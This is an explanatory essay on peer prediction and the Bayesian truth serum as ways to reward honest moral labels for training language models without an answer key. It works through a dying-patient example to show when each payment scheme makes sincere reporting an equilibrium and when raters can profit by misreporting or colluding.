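# Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum for rewarding moral judgments that cannot be verified

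## Paying for moral judgments that nobody can check

Peer prediction, the Bayesian truth serum and the surprisingly popular rule are methods for collecting answers that nobody can check. The first two set a person's pay by comparing her answer with other people's, and the third uses people's guesses about one another to choose a single answer for the group. Economists and computer scientists proposed such methods for product reviews, surveys and long-range forecasts, and they call the problem information elicitation without verification. Moral questions fit that description at least as well as product reviews do, because there is no answer key and nobody can prove that a respondent answered carelessly or insincerely.

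Suppose a team building a language model wants several thousand moral labels to train or test the model. A moral label here is a short answer, such as "wrong" or "not wrong", to a moral question about a particular case. The reporters who supply the labels may be people (raters) or other models, which receive a numerical reward during training instead of money. The team wants honest, thoughtful labels and has to decide what to reward.

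The team can pay for accurate weather forecasts because it can later observe the weather. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 payment methods, advises against comparing reporters with each other whenever the truth is available. Someone whose pay depends only on the truth does best by stating her real belief, whatever the other reporters do. Even a small chance of a check is enough. For example, a funder who wants honest opinions on whether ten studies would replicate can promise to repeat one of them and pay according to the result. The team can't run a check like this on moral labels. It could appoint a panel of ethicists and pay raters for agreeing with the panel, but raters would then be paid for predicting the panel's answers.

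A flat fee per label is the obvious fallback. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which introduced peer prediction, describes two problems with relying on people to give opinions for the benefit of others. First, forming an opinion takes time, and a flat fee pays the same whether or not the rater makes the effort. Staff at the discussion site Slashdot, where users earned points for moderating, noticed ratings coming in faster than anyone could have read the comments. Second, raters may not report their honest opinions, because they want to be nice or to look good. Both problems seem likely to be worse for moral questions, where a respectable answer is often easy to guess and raters lose nothing by giving it.

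### One case and two states of opinion

Take the question whether it is wrong to lie to a dying patient to spare the patient distress. Suppose that opinion among raters is in one of two states. In one state 50% of raters judge the lie wrong, and in the other 10% do. Nobody knows which state holds, and the two are equally likely. (The percentages are invented, to keep the arithmetic short.)

Each rater reads the case and privately forms a judgment, called her signal. She then submits a report, which may differ from her signal. The report is sincere if it matches the signal, though it can still be mistaken.

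A rater's own view also tells her something about everyone else's. Before reading the case, she puts the chance that a randomly chosen rater judges the lie wrong at 30%, the average of 50% and 10%. Now suppose she judges it wrong herself. That verdict is five times as common in the first state as in the second, so by Bayes' rule she raises her probability for the 50% state from one half to five sixths:

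(½ × 0.50) ÷ 0.30 = 5/6

Her estimate of the chance that another rater agrees with her is then

5/6 × 0.50 + 1/6 × 0.10 ≈ 0.43

A rater who judges the lie not wrong lowers her probability for the 50% state to (½ × 0.50) ÷ 0.70 = 5/14, or about 36%, so she expects 24% of the others to judge the lie wrong.

| Rater's own view | Probability she gives the 50% state | Chance that a peer judges the lie wrong | Chance that a peer judges it not wrong |
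|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 83% | 43% | 57% |
| Not wrong | 36% | 24% | 76% |

The calculation assumes a common prior, meaning that all reporters start with the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Here, every rater knows the two percentages and considers the two states equally likely. Whether this assumption is realistic is disputed. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017), which proposes its own payment method, calls it applicable in many practical settings, including networks of people who take measurements and polls that ask for predictions. Lehmann points to public datasets in which respondents often start with very different beliefs. For moral questions, Lehmann's position seems the stronger of the two, since people who disagree about lying to patients may well also disagree about how unusual their own view is.

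The moral verdict itself is beyond checking, but a rater's forecast of other raters' answers is not, because the team can look at what they answered. To get an honest forecast the team needs a proper scoring rule, meaning a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states her real belief. The logarithmic scoring rule is the one to know. If the forecaster gave probability q to the thing that then happened, her score is ln q, the natural logarithm of q. Suppose she believes that a peer will answer "wrong" with probability p, and she announces q. Her expected score is

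p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of this expression in q is p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q), which is zero only at q = p, where the expression is at its maximum. A rater who believes 43% and reports 43% expects a score of −0.68. Reporting 60% would lower the expected score to −0.74, and reporting 20% would lower it to −0.82.

The scores are negative, but Miller and colleagues point out that the team can multiply them all by a positive number and add a constant without removing the incentive to be honest. A larger multiplier makes effort more worthwhile, and the constant keeps raters from losing money. However, ln q falls without limit as q approaches zero, so a forecaster who calls something impossible faces an unbounded loss if it happens.

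### What happens when the team pays for a match

A simpler way to pay raters without an answer key, and probably the first that most people would think of, is to give two raters the same case and pay both if their answers agree. Researchers call this output agreement, and it has worked on a large scale. Players labelled more than a hundred million images in the ESP game, an online game in which two strangers see the same picture and score when they type the same word.

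Suppose a rater earns a dollar for matching her peer on the case of the dying patient. If she judges the lie wrong and assumes that her peer will be sincere, she has a 43% chance of a match if she reports her view and a 57% chance if she reports the opposite. Misreporting therefore raises her expected payment by 14 cents. Learning the true state would not give her a reason to be sincere either, because "not wrong" matches 90% of the time in the 10% state and does exactly as well as "wrong" in the 50% state. A rater who judges the lie not wrong does better by being sincere, which gives her a 76% chance of a match.

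Miller and colleagues describe the same problem with an eBay seller who has an excellent record. A buyer who has a bad experience still expects the next buyer to have a good one, so a reward for agreeing with the next buyer would keep her from reporting her complaint. Such a reward discourages honest reports from people with unusual information.

In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no single reporter can gain by changing what she does while the others carry on as they are. An equilibrium is truthful if everyone in it reports sincerely. Payment for matching has no truthful equilibrium in the dying-patient case, because the raters who judge the lie wrong would each do better by switching to "not wrong". Once they have switched, every rater gives that answer and earns the full dollar, compared with an average of 66 cents if all had been sincere. This is an uninformative equilibrium,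 meaning that everyone gives the same answer regardless of signal. Everyone answering "wrong" would be another. The team would receive the same unanimous labels in either state of opinion.

Matching does not always fail in this way. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) states the condition for sincerity to be an equilibrium when there are two possible answers. Whichever signal a rater receives, they must think a peer is more likely to have received the same signal than the other one. If the first state is changed from 50% to 70%, a rater who judges the lie wrong expects 62.5% agreement, and both kinds of rater now expect to earn more by answering sincerely. Only the spread of opinion has changed, not the patient or the lie, so whether the team gets honest labels depends on how popular the minority view is. The uninformative equilibria remain in the 70% version, and raters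 still earn more in them than by answering sincerely.

People often overestimate how many others share their opinion, which psychologists call the false-consensus effect. This bias could also make the scheme work, because a rater who wrongly believes that most people agree with her will report sincerely for the money. Some dissenters surely don't realize that they are in the minority, but it would be strange for a labelling project to depend on that.

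Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, proved that when reporters see their situation clearly, payment for matching can reliably collect common knowledge, meaning whatever all the reporters know, know that the others know, and so on. A player of the image game who recognises a woodcock types "bird", because the other player may not know woodcocks. In the dying-patient case the common knowledge is the prior, under which 70% of views are "not wrong", so the team pays to learn what every rater could have told it before reading the case. They also proved that no method without verification can reliably collect anything finer than common knowledge unless its designer assumes something about how the reporters' information is structured, and that virtually all such methods have uninformative equilibria.

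Any repair has to assume something about the raters. One repair is to pay two dollars for a match on "wrong" and one dollar for a match on "not wrong". The rater who judges the lie wrong now expects 87 cents from answering sincerely and 57 from misreporting, while the rater who judges it not wrong expects 76 cents from answering sincerely and 49 from misreporting. Sincerity is therefore an equilibrium again. But the team had to know the two states and their odds to pick those amounts. The bonus works only if a match on "wrong" pays between about 1.3 and 3.1 times as much as a match on "not wrong". The raters can also earn two dollars each by all agreeing to answer "wrong".

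*A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (2026) describes a related mechanism that rewards or penalises reporters according to whether they agree with the group's final answer, without asking for their beliefs. The paper also works out how large the rewards and penalties must be to give reporters a reason to cooperate.

### Sincere opinion, prevailing norm, correct answer

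So far, the team has wanted to learn what raters really think. That is one of three things it might want from a moral label, and paying raters for matching answers suits one of the other two fairly well.

Some economists pay people to match each other's answers because they want to know the prevailing norm. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Krupka and Weber, 2013) defines a social norm as a collective perception, among members of a population, of how appropriate an action is. Respondents read about a choice that somebody faces and rated each possible action on a four-point scale from "very socially inappropriate" to "very socially appropriate". They earned money for giving the same rating as others, which was meant to stop them from reporting their personal preferences. People who need to agree but cannot talk fall back on what they all recognise as the accepted view. The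 design relies on this tendency, which would ruin the labels in the dying-patient case.

A person can know the local norm and personally disagree with it. *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a foreign student at an American university who knows that the local norm for a lunch tip is 12% to 15% but thinks 5% is fine. He could honestly give the first answer if asked about the norm and the second if asked for his own opinion. In the paper's experiment, participants rated seven possible tips on a ten-dollar lunch and seven arrival times for a meeting, once to match a fellow student, once to match someone born in the same country, and once, unpaid, to state their own belief. The matched ratings changed with the group that participants were trying to match, and they tracked independent accounts of the norm, such as tipping guides for travellers, more closely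 than the personal beliefs did.

That is decent evidence that the two targets differ in practice, although the personal question always came last and never carried a reward, so order and money may account for some of the gap. A matched rating also doesn't have to reflect a norm. Fallucchi and Nosenzo, in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, note that people who want to match may coordinate on anything else that stands out, which would distort the measurement. They designed experiments to test how vulnerable the method is to this.

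The remaining target is the correct answer, if moral questions have correct answers that a payment could track. Neither opinion nor the norm determines it. The two states in the dying-patient case are facts about raters, so a team that learns that 10% of them judge the lie wrong, rather than 50%, learns how common that view is but not whether it is right. The norm could be enough for a team that wants its model to predict how people will react to a doctor's lie. A team that wants the model to represent the range of moral opinion, including minority views, needs sincere reports. A team that wants the model to judge well needs more than either, because if the lie is wrong and only 10% of raters judge it so, nine out of ten sincere labels are mistaken.

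## How peer prediction scores one report against another

The two-dollar bonus in the dying-patient case worked only because the team knew both states of opinion and could choose the amounts to suit them. In 2005, Miller and colleagues published peer prediction, a general procedure for choosing such amounts, in *Management Science*. Raters still submit only a label. The team treats each label as a forecast of another rater's answer and uses a proper scoring rule to set the payment.

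### From a label to a forecast

In the dying-patient case the procedure has four steps.

1. A rater reads the case and reports "wrong" or "not wrong".
2. The team picks another rater of the same case at random to serve as her peer.
3. The team uses Bayes' rule to work out what her report implies about the peer. If she reported "wrong", the forecast is a 43% chance that the peer will also answer "wrong". If she reported "not wrong", it is 24%.
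4. The team looks up the peer's report and pays her the natural logarithm of the probability that her forecast gave to it.

| Rater's report | Forecast that the peer answers "wrong" | Score if the peer answers "wrong" | Score if the peer answers "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 43.3% | −0.836 | −0.568 |
| Not wrong | 24.3% | −1.415 | −0.278 |

Take a rater who judges the lie wrong and expects her peer to be sincere. A sincere report produces the 43% forecast that she really holds, with the expected score of −0.68 worked out earlier. Her expected score for the opposite report is

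0.433 × (−1.415) + 0.567 × (−0.278) ≈ −0.77

A rater who judges the lie not wrong expects a score of −0.55 for reporting that judgment and −0.63 for reporting the opposite. Sincere reporting is therefore an equilibrium, even though raters who judge the lie wrong know they are probably in the minority.

A rater who reports "wrong" scores better when her peer disagrees than when her peer agrees, because the forecast still leans towards "not wrong" after her report. To decide what to report, she has to compare the two rows. Reporting "wrong" instead of "not wrong" raises her score by 0.58 if the peer answers "wrong" and lowers it by 0.29 if the peer doesn't, so it raises her expected score whenever she puts the chance that the peer answers "wrong" above about one third. Raters who judge the lie wrong put that chance at 43%, and the others put it at 24%.

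Raters don't have to do any of this arithmetic, though they do have to trust the team to do it properly. They also have to bother to read the case, and here the incentive is weak. A rater who skips the case and always answers "not wrong" expects a score of −0.62, while one who reads it and answers sincerely averages −0.59. A multiplier would strengthen it, and Miller and colleagues show that reading becomes worthwhile once the multiplier is larger than

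c ÷ (Z₁ − Z₀)

where c is what reading costs the rater, Z₁ is her expected score if she reads and Z₀ is her best expected score if she doesn't. If reading takes 20 cents' worth of her time, the multiplier has to be about 7.7. With a constant just large enough to prevent losses, the team ends up paying about $6.30 per label on average. Miller and colleagues suggest scoring each rater against several peers and paying the average, to help raters who dislike risk. With a large number of peers, that would cut the cost in this example to just under $2.

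### What the raters and the team have to know

The forecasts are right only if the raters share a prior and the team knows what it is. A rater who judges the lie wrong but thinks only one person in five agrees with her would earn more by answering "not wrong", because her estimate is below one third. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters report any unusual beliefs about their peers, preferably before they see the item, since they may unconsciously revise those beliefs afterwards. The team could estimate the prior from past data by counting how often 10% of raters gave a certain answer, how often 20% did, and so on.

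A rater's signal must also change her forecast of other people's answers. Miller and colleagues call this condition stochastic relevance and show that, in their model, it fails only by coincidence. But it can nearly fail. If a well-known poll has established that 30% of people judge the lie wrong, a rater learns nothing more about her peer from her own view. Either report then leads to the same 30% forecast and earns the same score. Moral questions that pollsters have asked for decades may therefore be poor candidates for peer prediction.

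A rater may also know something about her peers beyond what her own judgment tells her, which is a more awkward problem for moral questions. Miller and colleagues give the example of an economist on a review panel who has her own opinion of a proposal and a sense of how the computer scientists will see it. She may shade her report so that the team's forecast comes closer to what she expects. Yes-men similarly tell the boss what they think the boss believes, and in the model that Miller and colleagues cite, no scoring rule can recover a yes-man's own opinion from his report.

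On moral questions, most people probably have both a view of their own and a sense of what others think, like the foreign student who knew the local norm for tipping but disagreed with it. If a rater judges the lie wrong but believes that nearly everyone defends such lies, peer prediction pays her to report the norm. Miller and colleagues recommend asking about each dimension separately, so that nothing else the rater knows would help predict her peer's answer. In the dying-patient case, the team would have to ask the rater for her own verdict and, separately, the verdict she thinks most people would give.

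*Peer Truth Serum* proposes a payment for which the team needs less information. The team keeps a running record of how often earlier raters gave each answer to the same question, and it publishes these frequencies. If R(x) is the published frequency of answer x, a rater who reports x earns

1 ÷ R(x) if her peer also reports x, and nothing otherwise.

With frequencies of 30% for "wrong" and 70% for "not wrong", a match on "wrong" pays $3.33 and a match on "not wrong" pays $1.43. The rater who judges the lie wrong expects $1.44 from a sincere report and 81 cents from an insincere one. The rater who judges it not wrong expects $1.08 from a sincere report and 81 cents from an insincere one. Sincerity is an equilibrium in this case if the larger payment is between 1.3 and 3.1 times the smaller. Here it is about 2.3 times the smaller, and the team did not have to know the two states to set these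 payments.

Plain matching requires each rater to think her own answer the likeliest one from a peer. As *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) explains, Peer Truth Serum relaxes this to a condition known as self-prediction:

P(peer gives x | rater's signal is x) ÷ P(x) > P(peer gives y | rater's signal is x) ÷ P(y), for every other answer y

In other words, holding a view must raise a rater's estimate of how common that view is by a larger proportion than it raises her estimate for any other view. Raters can differ in how much their own view changes their estimates, which the 2005 method does not allow. They still need a common prior, and the published frequencies have to be close to it. Publishing the frequencies is a drawback for moral questions, because a rater who sees that 70% of earlier raters chose "not wrong" may change her mind about the case or decide that it isn't worth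 thinking about.

### When everyone gives the same answer

Sincerity is an equilibrium under both methods, but it isn't the only one. Suppose that every rater in the dying-patient case answers "not wrong" without reading. Under the 2005 method each scores −0.28, and a rater who switched to "wrong" would score −0.57, so nobody has a reason to switch. The sincere average is −0.59, so raters score higher in this uninformative equilibrium, and they avoid the work of reading. Everyone answering "wrong" is also an equilibrium, but each rater then scores only −0.84.

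Under Peer Truth Serum, raters are tempted to give the rare answer. If they all answer "wrong", each collects $3.33, compared with an average of $1.19 for answering sincerely. If the team keeps updating the frequencies, the payment for matching on "wrong" falls towards $1 as its recorded share approaches 100%, but the team would meanwhile have paid a good deal for worthless labels.

Changing the payment amounts would not solve the problem for a single case. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a 2005 proof of this by Jurca and Faltings for two raters, one question and two possible answers. If a payment rule uses only the labels and makes sincere reporting an equilibrium, it also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more.

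Miller and colleagues describe a partial remedy in which the team charges each rater some other rater's score. Payments then add up to zero whatever the raters do, so as a group they neither gain nor lose by all giving the same answer. A rater who finds the cases tedious would still prefer the equilibrium in which nobody reads them.

### Comparing many cases

Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way around this in 2013, for questions with two possible answers. Their method uses a batch of cases instead of a single one. The team picks a case that two raters have both labelled and pays each of them a dollar if their labels match. It then takes the first rater's label on a second case and the other rater's label on a third, and subtracts a dollar if those match. The raters don't know beforehand which cases the team will use for which purpose. If r₁(a) is the first rater's label on case a, the payment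 to each rater is

[r₁(a) = r₂(a)] − [r₁(b) = r₂(c)]

where a bracket counts as 1 if the two labels are the same and 0 if they differ. Raters who simply like to say "not wrong" will match often on the same case, but they will match just as often on different cases. The subtraction removes that part of their agreement.

Here are six cases, labelled by two raters.

| Case | First rater | Second rater | Same label? |
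|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| 2 | Wrong | Wrong | Yes |
| 3 | Not wrong | Not wrong | Yes |
| 4 | Not wrong | Not wrong | Yes |
| 5 | Not wrong | Not wrong | Yes |
| 6 | Not wrong | Wrong | No |

The raters agree on five of the six cases, or 83%. When each of the first rater's labels is compared with the second rater's labels on the other five cases, 13 of the 30 pairs match, or 43%. The average payment is 83 − 43 = 40 cents.

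If both raters had answered "not wrong" on every case, their answers would have matched in 100% of comparisons on the same case and 100% of comparisons across different cases, so they would have earned nothing. If only the first rater had done so, her answers would have matched the second rater's on three of the six cases and in 15 of the 30 comparisons across different cases. Both rates are 50%, so she would again have earned nothing.

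The same calculation works for the running example if the batch contains many cases like that of the dying patient, each with its own even chance of being in the 50% state or the 10% state. Two sincere raters match 66% of the time on the same case and 58% of the time on different cases, so each expects to earn 8 cents. A rater who judges a case wrong expects to gain 13 cents by saying so, because her peer has a 43% chance of answering "wrong" on this case and a 30% chance on any other. If she answered "not wrong", she would expect to lose 13 cents. The team did not have to know any of these percentages.

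Answering "not wrong" to everything is still an equilibrium. If a rater's peers always give the same answer, her expected payment is zero whatever she does, so she has no reason to start reading the cases. But she and her peers earn less this way than they would if they all answered sincerely, which is an improvement on the single-case methods.

With more than two labels, raters can sometimes earn more by misreporting than by answering sincerely. Say the labels are "not wrong", "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong". A rater who judges a case very wrong will probably also expect more answers of "somewhat wrong" than usual. Two such raters can then earn more if both report "somewhat wrong" whenever they judge a case somewhat or very wrong. Shnayder and colleagues checked how common this is in 325,523 grades that students on online courses gave one another, covering 104 grading questions. The payment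 was safe from this kind of merging on about a third of the questions with three possible grades and on none of those with more. Scales of moral severity are ordered, as grades are, so they would probably have the same weakness.

Shnayder and colleagues' own method, Correlated Agreement, changes what counts as a match. For every pair of labels x and y, the team needs the sign of

Δ(x, y) = P(x, y) − P(x) P(y)

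where P(x, y) is the probability that two raters hold x and y on the same case. If Δ is positive, the pair turns up more often than chance would produce, and the team counts it as a match. If "somewhat wrong" and "very wrong" tend to go together, a rater gets full credit for either against the other and has no reason to merge them.

A rater's expected payment is the sum of Δ over all the pairs of signals whose reports count as matches. When raters report sincerely, this sum includes every positive Δ and no negative ones, so no other way of reporting can raise the expected payment. A rater who ignores the cases has an expected payment of zero, because each row and column of Δ adds up to zero.

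The team can estimate the signs from the reports, using one half of the batch to score the other half, but it then needs many cases. Correlated Agreement also can't separate labels with the same pattern of signs. *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021) gives the condition for strict truthfulness, which is that no two rows or columns of the table of signs are identical. Where two rows are identical, a rater loses nothing by using one label for both judgments. Shnayder and colleagues found identical rows or columns in roughly half of the grading questions.

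### Paying for information

These payments look like separate inventions, but Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, showed that one idea explains most of them. The team should pay each reporter the mutual information between her reports and a peer's. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In its standard form, due to Claude Shannon, it is

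I(X; Y) = Σ P(x, y) ln [ P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) P(y)) ]

where the sum runs over every pair of answers. It is zero when the two reports are independent. In the dying-patient case it comes to 0.0175, which is small because one rater's verdict says little about another's.

The 2005 method produces the same number. A team that knew only the prior would forecast a 30% chance of "wrong" from any rater, which has an expected logarithmic score of −0.611. Forecasts that use a sincere report average −0.593. The gain is 0.0175, so when the team pays by the logarithmic rule and everyone is sincere, it pays, on average, the mutual information plus a constant. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that the gain in logarithmic score always equals the Shannon mutual information.

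A reporter cannot raise the mutual information between her report and her peer's by altering her signal, as long as the signal is all she has to go on. Flipping a coin, hiding an unpopular view half the time or merging two labels can only destroy information about what her peer will say. If a rater who judges the lie wrong reports "not wrong" half the time, the mutual information between her report and a sincere peer's falls from 0.0175 to 0.0071. A rater who consistently swaps the two labels loses no information, so she earns the same as she would by reporting sincerely.

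Other measures of information have this property too. One of them is the sum of the absolute values of the entries in Δ. In the dying-patient case, the four entries each have an absolute value of 0.04, so the sum is 0.16. Half of that is 0.08, which matches the 8 cents that sincere raters expect from Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment. Kong and Schoenebeck show that half the sum equals the expected payment whenever raters are sincere and their signals are positively correlated.

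Payment by mutual information also gives a stronger guarantee than an equilibrium, because a sincere reporter does at least as well as she could with any other strategy, whatever her peers do. *More Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Finite Number of Tasks* (2021) calls a mechanism dominantly truthful if it has this property and also pays strictly more for sincerity than for uninformative answers when the peers are sincere. The second requirement rules out a flat fee, which meets the first because it pays the same for every report. If the peers' answers are uninformative, though, a reporter's payment is zero, so she gains nothing by making an effort.

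The team has to estimate mutual information from the labels. Kong and Schoenebeck's guarantee assumes an infinite number of questions. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) points out that Shannon mutual information has no exactly unbiased estimate from any fixed number of questions, because its formula isn't a polynomial in the probabilities.

Kong's later mechanism, in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks* (2019), avoids this by using a determinant, which is a polynomial. For two labels, the determinant of the table of joint probabilities is

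P(wrong, wrong) × P(not wrong, not wrong) − P(wrong, not wrong) × P(not wrong, wrong)

In the dying-patient case this is 0.13 × 0.53 − 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.04. The rater who loses her nerve half the time reduces it to 0.02, and a rater who always gives the same answer reduces it to zero. Kong's mechanism is dominantly truthful with two reporters and 2C questions, where C is the number of possible answers, so four cases are enough when the answers are "wrong" and "not wrong". It needs no prior knowledge of how opinion is distributed, but the guarantee assumes that each reporter follows the same strategy on every case.

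### Are moral cases alike enough to pool?

All the methods that use many cases treat them as repetitions of one task. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that a reporter has the same beliefs about every question before she forms her judgment, expects each to take the same effort, and sees them in random order. Shnayder and colleagues say that tasks may differ only in their signals. This is plausible for essays on the same topic. But a rater who reads about a lie to a dying patient and about a man who tortures a dog knows, before thinking about either, that people will answer the two differently.

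Each label is as likely to be used in the subtraction as in the bonus, so a rater's expected gain from reporting "wrong" is the chance that her peer answers "wrong" on this case, minus the share of "wrong" among her peer's other labels. Suppose the team puts the dying-patient case in a batch with enough cases of cruelty that half of all labels are "wrong". The rater who judges the lie wrong now expects to lose about 7 cents by being sincere (43 − 50) and to gain about 7 by answering "not wrong" (57 − 50). Both kinds of rater do better by being sincere only if the share of "wrong" in the rest of the batch is between 24% and 43%. The rater has the same reason to hide her view as under plain matching, except that it now depends on which other cases the team included.

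A mixed batch also lets raters earn money for stating the obvious. If half the cases are plainly wrong and half plainly fine, two raters will match on every case and on about half of the cross-comparisons. They earn about 50 cents per case without using any judgment, compared with 8 cents for honest work on cases like the dying patient's. They could earn as much by agreeing to base their reports on something easy to observe but unrelated to morality, such as the length of the text.

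The method needs cases that look alike in advance but on which opinion turns out to differ. A pool of similar cases, such as a hundred versions of the lie to a patient in which the illness and family vary, can fail because opinion is the same on all of them. If opinion is in the 50% state for every version or in the 10% state for every version, and nothing else links the raters' labels, two sincere raters will match no more often on the same version than on different ones, so their expected payment is zero.

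Deciding which of several thousand short comments are demeaning probably meets this requirement fairly well, because the comments resemble each other and raters can't tell in advance which ones most people will object to. For more varied material, the team could use earlier labels to group cases by how often people answer "wrong". The range of 24% to 43% in the running example suggests the groups wouldn't have to be very narrow. If the team has many raters for each case, it could instead use Peer Truth Serum, which compares answers with earlier answers to the same question and so needs no pool.

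Grouping would not help a rater who judges by a strict principle. Someone who believes lying is always wrong will sincerely label all hundred versions "wrong", and her expected payment is zero, the same as for a rater who never read them. If she can guess which versions other people find excusable, she can earn more by labelling those "not wrong".

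## How the Bayesian truth serum rewards answers more common than predicted

The team can use the Bayesian truth serum on a single case, without a pool of similar cases or knowledge of how opinion is distributed. To get the missing information, the team also asks each rater to predict how the others will answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed giving high scores to answers that are more common than the raters collectively predicted, rather than to the most common answers. He wanted a payment that does not favour consensus, so that a person who believes she is in the minority still does best by saying what she thinks.

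### The two parts of the score

Each rater submits an answer and a prediction report, which is her forecast of the share of raters who will give each answer. Her answer earns an information score. If half the raters give an answer that they predicted only 25% would give, it is surprisingly common and should score well. If they predicted 75%, it is surprisingly uncommon and should score badly. (The percentages come from Carvalho and Larson (2011), in *A Truth Serum for Sharing Rewards*.) For a rater who gives answer k,

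information score = ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ)

where x̄ₖ is the share of raters who gave answer k and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of the shares they predicted for it. To take a geometric mean, the team averages the logarithms of the predictions and converts the result back. The geometric mean of 10% and 40%, for example, is 20%. An answer with a 50% share scores +0.69 against a prediction of 25% and −0.41 against a prediction of 75%.

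The prediction report earns a prediction score:

prediction score = Σ x̄ₖ ln(yₖ ÷ x̄ₖ)

where yₖ is the share that this rater predicted for answer k, and the sum runs over all the answers. The score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It is the logarithmic scoring rule with a term added that the rater can't affect, so she does best by predicting what she really expects. Her total is

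information score + α × prediction score

where α is a positive weight that the team chooses. In a large group, one rater hardly changes the shares or the average prediction. Her answer therefore affects only her information score, and her forecast affects only her prediction score.

If anyone predicts 0% for an answer, the geometric mean of the predictions for that answer is zero, and the logarithm gives everyone who chose it an infinite information score. Carvalho and Larson avoid this by moving every share and prediction slightly towards an equal split between the answers. They can make the adjustment small enough that it barely affects anyone's incentives.

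### The dying patient again

Suppose a large group of sincere raters considers the lie to the dying patient. Those who judge it wrong predict that 43% of raters will say so, and those who judge it not wrong predict 24%. In the 50% state, half the raters submit each forecast, and the geometric mean of the forecasts is 32.4%. The actual share is 50%, so "wrong" has an information score of ln(0.50 ÷ 0.324) ≈ +0.43. In the 10% state, most raters submit the lower forecast, so the geometric mean is 26% and "wrong" scores −0.95.

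| State of opinion | Predicted share of "wrong" | Information score of "wrong" | Predicted share of "not wrong" | Information score of "not wrong" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% judge the lie wrong | 32.4% | +0.43 | 65.5% | −0.27 |
| 10% judge the lie wrong | 25.7% | −0.95 | 73.6% | +0.20 |

A rater who judges the lie wrong gives the 50% state a probability of five sixths. Her expected information score for saying so is

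5/6 × 0.43 + 1/6 × (−0.95) ≈ +0.20

If she answers "not wrong", she expects a score of −0.19. She still thinks that 57% of the other raters disagree with her, but being in the minority lowers her score only if her side turns out to be smaller than people predicted. A rater who judges the lie not wrong expects +0.03 for a sincere answer and −0.45 for an insincere one. Sincere answering is therefore an equilibrium, and the team did not need to know about the two states to achieve it.

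### Why people expect their own view to be underestimated

The rater who judges the lie wrong estimates that 43% of people agree with her. She knows that raters on the other side will put the figure at only 24%, because they don't have her verdict as evidence. The average prediction should therefore be lower than her own estimate, so she expects "wrong" to be more common than predicted. Raters who disagree with her likewise expect "not wrong" to be more common than predicted, because they estimate its share at 76% and know that her side will predict only 57%.

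Carvalho and Larson say the serum exploits the false-consensus effect. In this example, though, each side expects more support for its own answer than the other side expects for that answer, and this follows from Bayes' rule without any bias.

To turn this into a proof, take a single peer who holds signal j. Bayes' rule gives

x̄ₖ ÷ P(k | j) = P(actual state | signals k and j) ÷ P(actual state | signal j)

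The left side is the actual share of answer k divided by the share this peer predicted. The right side is the factor by which the peer's probability for the actual state would rise if she learned that another rater held signal k. For example, a peer who judges the lie not wrong gives the 50% state a probability of 36%. If she learned that someone else judged it wrong, she would raise this probability to 74%, about 2.06 times as much. The actual share of 50% is also about 2.06 times the 24% she predicted.

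The information score is the average logarithm of this ratio over all peers. A rater can't change the denominator, so choosing an answer amounts to announcing a probability for the actual state and being scored by the logarithmic rule. If she reports k, she announces the probability that someone with signals k and j would assign to that state. This is her real belief, given the peer's signal j, only if k is her own signal. The logarithmic rule gives the highest expected score for announcing a real belief, so she does best to report her true signal.

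Kong and Schoenebeck use mutual information to prove something further, which is that sincere raters earn a higher average information score than they would in any other equilibrium, apart from possible ties. When everyone is sincere, the average is

I(state of opinion; rater's signal | peer's signal)

The average information score is how much a rater's verdict reveals about the state of opinion to someone who already knows one peer's verdict. In the dying-patient case, a single verdict carries 0.102 of information about the state. A peer's verdict already supplies 0.0175 of that, the same figure as under peer prediction, which leaves an average score of 0.084.

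The raters might instead settle on another equilibrium, such as one in which half of those who judge the lie wrong hide their view. The prediction score still rewards them for forecasting the actual answers, so their forecasts account for the hiding. The average information score is then the mutual information between the altered answers and their distribution, given a peer's real signal. Altering the signals can't add information, so the average can't go up. In the extreme case, everyone answers "not wrong" and predicts that everyone will. The actual share of "not wrong" answers then equals the predicted share, so the information score is ln 1, or zero. With Carvalho and Larson's adjustment, a lone dissenter in a very large group would also score about zero, so she would have no reason to answer differently.

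However, the answers lose no information if all raters swap the labels, answering "wrong" when they mean "not wrong" and adjusting their forecasts to match. Kong and Schoenebeck prove that if the team knows nothing about the prior, any method that makes sincerity an equilibrium pays at least as much for some relabelling as for sincerity. They don't seem very worried, since swapping labels is unnatural and risky and takes as much effort as being sincere.

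### When the scores add up to zero

If the team sets α to 1, the scores of the whole group add up to zero. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026), which uses the serum as a training reward for a language model, notes that this holds whatever the respondents report. In the dying-patient case, the totals for sincere raters are as follows.

| State of opinion | Total score of a rater who answers "wrong" | Total score of a rater who answers "not wrong" |
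|---|---|---|
| 50% judge the lie wrong | +0.42 | −0.42 |
| 10% judge the lie wrong | −1.21 | +0.13 |

In the 10% state, each dissenter loses 1.21, which is split among nine other raters, who gain about 0.13 each. Because the scores sum to zero, this method may suit a team with a fixed budget, which can add a constant to every score and know the total cost in advance. Carvalho and Larson use this property to divide a fixed reward among colleagues who evaluate one another's work.

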